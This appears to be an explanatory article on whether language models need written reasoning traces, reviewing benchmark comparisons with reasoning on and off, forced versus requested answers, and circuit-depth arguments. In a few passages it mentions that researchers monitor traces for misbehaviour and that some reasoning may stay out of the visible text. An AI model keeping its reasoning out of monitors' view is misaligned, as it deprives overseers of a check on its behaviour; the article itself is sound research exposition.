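# Do language models need written reasoning to solve hard problems?

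## What a reasoning trace is, and what "necessary" could mean

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Language models are programs trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Many of these models solve more problems in mathematics, programming and logic when they write out their steps first, and since 2024 the largest developers have trained their models to do so at length. Researchers disagree about why this works. Some think today's models can't solve hard problems any other way. Others think the steps are a habit learned from human writing that larger or differently built models could drop. Whether models need traces affects how much AI systems cost to run. It also affects safety, because researchers read traces for signs of misbehaviour and couldn't do so if models stopped writing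 them.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the input tokens into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers. The last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. Software then adds that token to the input and runs the model again to produce the next one.

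A model has the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, has 94. A single pass through the layers still involves a great deal of arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes billions of computations that are reduced to the choice of one token.

A model that answers 62 × 79 at once has to compute all the partial products, carries and sums inside its layers, in the few passes that produce the digits of the answer. It could instead write out the steps: 9 × 62 = 558, then 70 × 62 = 4340, then 558 + 4340 = 4898. The passes that produce "558" only have to compute 9 × 62, and later passes have 558 in their input.

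A model can still get a smaller step wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B got both partial products of this same problem right, but wrote their total as 4858 and gave that as its answer. The same model wrote 4898 after a round of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn a reward.

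A model may not need written steps to multiply numbers this small. Baherwani and colleagues found that the large model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right without written steps, after seeing ten solved examples in the prompt. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason why longer numbers should be harder to multiply this way. The memory required for direct multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. With written steps, it stays nearly constant because the same few operations (one-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition) work for numbers of any length.

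Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each layer can use what the layers below it computed for the current token and for earlier ones. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom layer. They compare the trace to working memory, a store of intermediate results the model can use later.

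### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed language models' trouble with arithmetic partly to their fixed number of layers, which prevents a model that must answer in one pass from using more computation on a harder problem. They trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text recorded that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0. The models were trained to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while performance with a scratchpad improved with model size.

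After training to predict the output of short artificial Python programs, the model was 41.5% accurate with the scratchpad and 20% accurate without it. But on human-written programs, with only 374 tasks to learn from, the scratchpad model scored 5% and the direct one 10%. Nye and colleagues offered several reasons why written steps should help: the model can do more computation on problems that need it, it can refer back to stored results, and each written token commits it to a definite value, which should keep small numerical errors from accumulating.

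In early 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models needed no special training to write out their reasoning. They put eight worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example spells out that 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary prompt would just give 11. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts. On single-step problems, the worked examples helped very little or lowered scores. The benefit disappeared when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that the model was using them to reach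 the answer.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step". This raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy did not improve on commonsense questions. Kojima and colleagues described this pattern using psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow thinking in several steps.

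Asking for steps in the prompt, as in both of these papers, is called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model, by contrast, has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of these models. On the 2024 AIME, an examination for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% and the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. That gap does not isolate the effect of written steps, because the two models were trained differently and OpenAI does not report preventing GPT-4o from writing steps in its answers. Better evidence is that o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI gave it more time to think. Other developers followed with their own reasoning models, including the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with R1.

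Reasoning traces are now standard. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, trying to turn the trace off produces an error on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Google doesn't allow users to turn it off on Gemini 3.1 Pro either, though its guide lists fact retrieval and classification among the tasks that need no trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to the GPT-5.5 generation, still offers an effort setting of "none" and says traces usually run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. These product decisions are good evidence that developers think traces are worth the money, but weak evidence about whether models need them.

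### Raw traces, summaries and steps in the answer

The raw trace is ordinary text. Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026) shows how this works in gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose parameters anyone can download. The model outputs a special marker token, then its working, then another marker and the answer. Software detects the markers and sends the working to a separate stream. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should handle that stream, which its hosted models do not offer.

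Users of the closed models see at most a summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and no setting returns the original. Users still pay for the full trace. When OpenAI decided to hide o1's traces, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and a plan to monitor the traces for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring works only if the company does not train the trace to look acceptable.

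People in the field sometimes confuse the two. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a reporter that the company had released the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* explains that the company had actually released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another model. Such a summary can show how a proof goes, but not how much of the model's own text the proof depended on.

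A model with its trace switched off may still write steps such as "9 × 62 = 558" in its answer, as the models of 2022 did. This makes experiments easy to misread. If an evaluator only asks for the result alone, the model gives a requested answer, which may still contain steps. To rule steps out, the evaluator has to begin the answer for the model and cut it short, which makes it a forced answer. Baherwani and colleagues did the first part by placing the word "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply.

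### Four questions inside "necessary"

A model may write out steps it does not need. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much each contributes to what they observe in current models. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes steps that carry out the computation from steps that justify an answer the model has already chosen. Researchers test for this by cutting a trace short or altering it and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model relied on the trace in that case. Whether it could have solved the problem without a trace is a separate issue, which divides into four questions.

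**Possibility.** A trace is necessary in this sense if no setting of the same model's parameters could produce the answer in one pass. A failed experiment cannot show this, because a different training run might have succeeded, but a theorem can if it covers the whole class of models and problems. If a model answers new problems correctly when made to answer without a trace, then problems of that size don't need one. The claim has to specify the size because, as Nye and colleagues remark, a transformer may be large enough to memorise, in effect, every solution up to a certain length. The theorems therefore concern what happens as problems keep growing.

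**Efficiency.** In this sense, a trace is necessary if a model of a given size, with a given amount of compute, can't reach a given accuracy without one. The right test gives equal compute to a smaller model that writes steps and a larger one that gives forced answers, counting both the calculation used to build each model (training compute) and the calculation used each time it answers (inference compute). The result about memory and digits in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* belongs here, because a larger model can meet a memory requirement that grows with the square of the number of digits, up to a point.

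**Training material.** A model may need to see worked steps in training even if it can later answer directly. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without such steps, then comparing their answers when they are forced to respond directly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) partly tests this by training models on multiplication and varying the share of examples that include the schoolbook working. The models learned quickly when every example included it. When only 10% or 25% did, accuracy stayed near zero throughout the first stage of training, then rose to 100% with reinforcement learning. A small share of worked examples was therefore enough when reinforcement learning followed. The experiment does not show whether those models could later have learned to answer without the working, as in internalisation,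 which trains a model to give directly the answers it once reached through written steps.

**Human language.** Even if a model must pass intermediate results back to itself, they may not have to be in words that people can read. Korbak and colleagues think that models use readable language by default because they learned from human text, but that a model might come to give its tokens other meanings. Experimenters can test whether the words matter by replacing the steps with wrong ones, or with filler tokens such as rows of dots, and checking whether accuracy drops. Latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results as internal numbers instead of writing them down, would be the clearest counterexample to the need for readable words if it matched written steps on hard problems.

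The answers can differ. For example, someone may accept a proof that long computations require feeding intermediate results back into the model, but still think English is a poor format for those results. Someone else may think written traces are unnecessary in principle, but expect to keep using them for decades.

### The crutch view and the case for necessity

Calling written reasoning a crutch combines three claims, and the evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

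Few dispute that reasoning traces take their form from people. Wei and colleagues asked readers to consider their own thought process when solving a word problem, and OpenAI likened o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before replying. In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compared traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the words hardly matter. But most children who learn long multiplication from a teacher continue to need paper to do it, so the human origin of written reasoning doesn't settle whether models can do without it.

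A separate claim is that the steps make up for a weakness. Arithmetic is again the best illustration. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, and treats this as compensation for poor native arithmetic. The paper proposes a better way of representing numbers inside the model, which would make the weakness a design flaw that engineers could fix.

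The claim that growth will remove the need for written reasoning is a forecast, and "growth" can mean more layers, more training or a new design. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to work toward this because short outputs are cheaper to serve and competitors cannot copy reasoning that never appears in the text.

Some people think written reasoning is necessary because, in many hard problems, each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can do in a single pass, and only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Past a certain number of steps, the model therefore has to write, and adding layers only raises that number. Korbak and colleagues draw this conclusion for "sufficiently difficult tasks", but they limit it to transformers and warn that some of the reasoning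 may still stay out of the text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the argument some historical support, attributing most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to reasoning outside the single pass.

A defender of the crutch view can accept that such a limit exists but deny that it is where people suppose. A trained model may recognise at a glance, or carry out in parallel, steps that a person has to take in order. Text also carries much less information than the model's internal computation. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a single pass involves thousands of internal vectors, each a long list of numbers. Baherwani and colleagues expect reasoning without words to emerge for this reason. On this view, the need for text comes from one particular design, and a model that could feed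 its internal vectors back into its first layer would not have it. Models are also getting better at tasks without written steps. Redwood Research measured the length of the tasks they can complete this way, counted in the time a person would take. It found that this length doubles about half as fast as it does for software tasks with written reasoning, where Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling every 182 days.

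## How many points written reasoning adds

It is difficult to find a published comparison that supports a common argument against the need for written reasoning, which is that it adds only a few percentage points to benchmark scores. (A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is normally the share that a model gets right.) For the argument to hold, the gain must be small, the benchmark must contain hard problems, and the lower score must come from a model that wrote no steps. If one comparison met all three conditions, the model could solve most of its hard problems in the few passes that produce an answer. Published comparisons often meet only one or two.

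### Small gains and where they occur

The most thorough evidence for small gains comes from a survey, *To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not conclude from this rise that written steps are better, because writing them takes more computation and a fair test would give the direct answers the same amount.

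Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K (school word problems) and 41.6 points on MATH (competition problems). They made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system. By this definition, "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river to hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not.

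They also divided the work on mathematical and logical problems into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, or carrying out the calculation. Written reasoning helped mostly with execution. Models did even better when they wrote only the plan and a conventional solver did the rest. The small average gain on other tasks is therefore little evidence of whether a model can do a long calculation without writing, since few of those tasks contain one.

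*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tests something closer to the claim as people usually state it. It covers eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Each model answered every question 25 times when told to "Think step by step" and 25 times when told to answer directly, without explanation or thinking. The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini Flash 2.5. Replies took 20% to 80% longer with that instruction.

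The gains here are small and the questions are hard, but these three are reasoning models and neither instruction switched off their built-in reasoning, so both sides of the comparison included a reasoning trace. The experiment measured the effect of telling a model to reason when it already does, and a difference of about three points either way is what one would expect. The result is useful to people who write prompts, but it is close to irrelevant as evidence about the value of traces.

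The other five models in the Wharton report had no built-in reasoning. Their gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could have been chance, to 13.5 for Gemini Flash 2.0. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained 11.7. Several of the five wrote out some reasoning when the prompt gave no instruction either way.

### Scores with reasoning on and off

Large gains are common in competition mathematics. o1-preview, the early version of o1, solved about 45% of the 2024 AIME problems, several times GPT-4o's share, though the two models were trained differently. Later comparisons can test the same model with and without written reasoning, because several developers have released models that let users turn it on or off.

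*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory's report on its open-weight models of that name (models whose parameters anyone can download), gives scores for each setting. These are some of the results for the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in percent:

| Benchmark | Content | Reasoning off | Maximum effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software | 52.1 | 55.4 | 3.3 |
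| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | 82.9 | 87.5 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 73.6 | 80.6 | 7.0 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 45.0 | 57.9 | 12.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 72.9 | 90.1 | 17.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 7.7 | 37.7 | 30.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 35.3 | 89.8 | 54.5 |
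| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 31.7 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
| Apex Shortlist | Very hard competition mathematics | 9.2 | 90.2 | 81.0 |

Written reasoning adds less than five points to this model's score on MMLU-Pro but 81 points on the Apex Shortlist, so whether the measured gain is small depends on the benchmark.

These figures compare short written solutions with very long ones, rather than writing with not writing. DeepSeek's standard prompt for mathematics includes an instruction to reason step by step, and the report mentions no exception for the mode with reasoning off. That mode removes the separate trace, but the model could still work through an HMMT problem in its answer, within a limit of 8,000 tokens for prompt and reply. The limit at maximum effort was 384,000 tokens, and the maximum-effort runs in mathematics also used a different prompt, which requested a rigorous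 proof. Removing the short solution as well would presumably widen the 63.5-point gap.

A comparison of model sizes in the same results supports this reading. With reasoning off, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the larger model on HMMT, by 40.8% to 31.7%, and on IMOAnswerBench, by 41.9% to 35.3%. If these scores measured how much mathematics a model can do inside its layers, the larger model should have scored higher. One possible explanation is that the smaller model writes longer solutions when reasoning is off.

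The small gains on software repair also need careful interpretation. In those tests the model works as an agent. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, for up to 500 rounds. Each command and result goes back into its input, so even with the trace off, the model has a long written record of intermediate results to build on. This is probably one reason the trace adds only three to seven points.

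Developers don't always publish scores both with and without written reasoning. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of about 750 billion parameters, gives a single score per benchmark in its main results and allows up to 131,072 tokens of output on most reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), compares more reasoning with less, using an effort setting from 1 to 100. DeepSeek created this setting by penalising long traces more heavily at low settings during reinforcement learning. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about two and a half times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last few points matter to a user deciding whether to pay for maximum effort, but they don't measure how much the first thousand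 tokens of reasoning add.

The gain from reasoning also varies between benchmarks for small models. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) includes scores for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Turning its reasoning on raised its score from 82.2% to 92.0% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and from 20.7% to 61.7% on the 2024 AIME. With reasoning off, its replies were still about a fifth as long as with reasoning on for MATH-500, and two fifths as long for AIME, which is more text than it takes to state a number.

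Further training can also change the gain on the same benchmark. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.85 points higher with reasoning than without on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions that graders mark against a list of criteria. The developers of a medical model then trained two versions of Gemma further, one to reason first and one to answer directly. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), both versions improved, but the gap between them grew to 9.61 points in favor of the reasoning version. The gain on these questions therefore depends at least partly on how developers train the model to use its written reasoning.

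### Requested and forced answers

None of these comparisons shows what the model wrote when it was supposed to answer without reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined this in six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum if a model had no off setting, and had another model judge whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference. On open-ended mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least one such step in 99.9% of its replies.

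Strictly instructing the models to answer these problems without any reasoning lowered the share of replies with visible reasoning from almost 100% to 62% across all models. Accuracy fell by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning could be turned off fully. For four models, Lei and colleagues also began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and the opening of an answer box, then scored whatever came first in the box. Average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended problems, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice questions, and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions.

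Lei and colleagues did not cut the replies short, so the answers were not fully forced, and some models still put working inside the box. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared fully forced answers with answers that were only requested. They first collected 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

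Ariel and colleagues then gave 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters, the same questions in three ways: with a chain-of-thought prompt, with a request for the final answer alone, and with a forced answer of at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Because small changes in wording can shift scores, they repeated every test with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

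When asked for only the answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, some models always did this and others never did. A language model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for steps toward the solution, and it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. It found such a step in 44% to 68% of the long answers, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Models were also more likely to give long answers to harder questions, where the extra text would help most.

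Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over its forced direct answers. Both comparisons use the same step-by-step answers, so the difference between the two gains comes entirely from the direct answers.

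Most of the discrepancy follows from how often the model wrote long answers. Call its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting *C*, its accuracy when forced *F* and its accuracy when requested *R*, and let *w* be the share of requested answers that run long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and so *C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

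The gain over requested answers includes only the part of the true gain that comes from questions the model answered briefly. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. This is close to the 2.7 points that Ariel and colleagues measured (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9).

The assumption behind the formula is only roughly right. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to answer directly and 46.9% right with chain-of-thought prompting. The long answers therefore closed about 70% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy. The formula also failed on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of its answers are long names, so length doesn't show whether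 a model reasoned. The median gain from chain-of-thought prompting there was also only 0.7 points.

A model forced to answer directly may also do worse simply because someone else has begun its reply. Ariel and colleagues found one model whose behaviour changed unusually when they did this, and they conclude that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning. Some of the 16 points could therefore come from starting the model's reply for it. On the other hand, chain-of-thought prompting with the reasoning mode off produces much less text than a full trace, and MATH-500 is no longer a hard benchmark for leading models. The 16 points estimate what a modest amount of writing adds on moderately difficult problems.

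The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to need written reasoning most. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more over requested answers gained less over forced ones. On MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy in a model's forced answers went with about 1.07 more points of gain from chain-of-thought prompting. When Ariel and colleagues measured both accuracy and gain using requested answers, the figure was 0.03. On GSM8K, stronger models appeared to gain less over requested answers but gained more over forced ones.

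Compared with forced answers, writing out the reasoning helped the stronger models in this panel more than the weaker ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the steps only made up for weakness, and it bears on the prediction that larger or better models will stop needing them. Meincke and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting mostly helps models that don't already reason, especially older or smaller ones, but they compared it with requested answers, not forced ones. The pattern in this panel can't continue indefinitely, because a model that gets 90% of its forced answers right can gain at most ten points. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, mostly gained amounts within the range of the smaller ones, but there was only one model of each size, too few to show a trend.

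### The NoThinking experiment

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, reported what looks like direct evidence for the crutch view. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model normally writes a long trace in a marked section and then a solution. In a method they called NoThinking, they filled the marked section with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let the model continue.

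NoThinking did as well as normal reasoning on two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, where the model writes proofs that a computer can check, and it used less than a third of the tokens. It did worse on competition mathematics and programming when given a single attempt. It caught up when Ma and colleagues drew many answers to each problem, up to 64, and counted it as solved if any was right. That measure is sensible when a program can pick out the correct answer, as with formal proofs, but a user who gets only one answer to a mathematics problem doesn't benefit from the others.

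NoThinking also scored higher when both methods were limited to very few tokens. With a limit of 700 tokens on AMC 2023, an American school competition, it scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% for normal reasoning. When a model reached the limit, the evaluators made it give a final answer at once. With normal reasoning, the model would often still have been exploring at that point, while with NoThinking it used its tokens to write a compact solution. With a limit of about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning scored higher on single attempts.

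The model wrote out steps in both conditions. The prompt emptied the trace section but did not restrict the solution that followed, which Ma and colleagues describe as stepwise. On LiveCodeBench, removing the trace barely reduced the number of tokens. The experiment is good evidence that long traces contain a lot of waste, and that several short attempts can be a better use of computation than one long one. It does not test whether the model could have found the answers without writing, which would have required forcing the answer straight after the empty trace.

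### Why points mislead

A three-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 53% removes 6% of the errors, while going from 94% to 97% removes half of them. The second improvement is often worth far more in practice. If a job has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that is 94% reliable on each step finishes the job correctly 29% of the time. At 97%, it does so 54% of the time.

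*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares models' scores with reasoning on and off on the LSAT, the multiple-choice entrance test for American law schools. On an official test of 77 questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's score by 5.2 points, from 93.5% to 98.7%, and cut its wrong answers from five to one. Claude Opus 4 went from seven wrong answers to one. GPT-5's four-question gain could be luck, but on a larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Claude gained 2.5, and these improvements were too consistent to be luck. The gains are small partly because both models made few mistakes without reasoning.

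Averages can also hide large gains on hard questions. Suppose a model can answer 90 of a benchmark's 100 questions at once and needs written steps for the other ten. If it solves six of those ten by writing, its overall score rises by only six points, from 90% to 96%, but its score on the ten hard questions rises from 0% to 60%. Sprague and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, where nearly all of the gain came from questions that involve equations. On the larger LSAT set, Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension, so the average gain describes neither. A small average gain on a benchmark that contains some hard problems therefore doesn't show that written reasoning adds little on those problems. They would have to make up most of the benchmark or be reported separately.

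Multiple-choice questions shrink the measured gain further, because guessing raises the lower score more than the higher one. A model that knows half the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average. If written steps raise the share it knows to 70%, its average score rises to 77.5%, so a true gain of 20 points is measured as 15. Answer options also help because a model can check them against the question. When Lei and colleagues removed the options from numerical questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off fell from 77.8% to 52.6%.

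The benefit of written reasoning is better measured by comparing the hardest problems a model can solve with and without it, or by estimating how much additional training would have produced the same gain. Benchmark points don't measure either unless all the problems are about equally difficult.

### Where reasoning helps little or hurts

Models sometimes follow simple instructions less well after written reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every instruction by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The loss was largest in the smallest model but did not shrink steadily as the models got larger.

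Written reasoning has mixed effects when a model controls a body. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on choosing actions for agents that had to perceive their surroundings and move through them. Reasoning before each action improved perception and planning, especially in tasks that needed long-term plans, but it lowered success at navigation and at aligning the agent precisely. The paper suggests that too much reasoning interferes with basic actions, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

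The best-known case against reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), which tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The paper compared reasoning models with closely related models that did not write a trace, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off. On small puzzles, the models without traces did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large ones, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

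Critics replied that the failures on large puzzles came partly from the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that moving a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves and that the models had to list every one. For 15 discs that is 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write it. Some larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and models were marked wrong for not solving them.

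The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for the cases it covers. The objection about length is weaker, because models were already failing at around ten discs, where the 1,023 moves required would have fitted in the output. Still, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will produce a perfect list of that length only about 36% of the time. The Apple results show that traces did not make these models reliable over very long sequences. They don't show that the models could do without writing, because every model in the comparison wrote out the steps of the Tower of Hanoi as its answer. The middle range is evidence in favour of traces, because there models that wrote them solved puzzles that models writing only a list of moves did not.

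## Why some problems call for many steps in sequence

The Apple puzzles are evidence about particular models. The argument that some problems need many steps in sequence would apply to every transformer, however it was trained. It has three premises:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence during one forward pass.
2. Some problems require more operations in sequence as they get larger.
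3. A written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

If all three are true, any transformer has to write out its reasoning once a problem gets large enough. The argument is about serial depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, regardless of how many others run in parallel. Nearly all of the billions of operations in a single pass run in parallel.

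### Circuits and their depth

Some tasks that people do in sequence can be done largely in parallel. Someone adding eight numbers one at a time performs seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes three rounds if the additions in each round happen at the same time. A million numbers take 20 rounds. A shallow circuit can also work out all the carries in long addition at once, even though each carry depends on the digits to its right.

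A circuit, in this sense, is a network of gates connected by wires, with no loops. Each gate performs a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT on the bits it receives. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so computer scientists ask how size and depth must grow as the input length, *n*, increases. They normally require the size to be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

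The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that such circuits can solve at constant depth, so circuits for longer inputs may have more gates but are no deeper. The gates may take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class NC<sup>1</sup> allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of *n*, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of levels. P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, including many for which nobody knows a shallow circuit. TC<sup>0</sup> lies inside NC<sup>1</sup>, which lies inside P.

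*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier finding that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them up across the tokens and compares them. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do this, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

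### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to give the final order. With four swaps, the row changes like this:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Places 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Places 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Writing the row after every swap makes the task easy for a model, because each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap. With more swaps, the trace gets longer, but the work for each row stays the same.

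A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers, but it doesn't have to do so in order. It can merge the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, which moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1 and the cup in place 3 to place 2. It can merge the last two swaps at the same time and then combine the two results. Each round of merging halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. This puts the problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. If each round takes a few layers, a model with a fixed number of layers can't complete enough rounds once the sequence of swaps is long enough.

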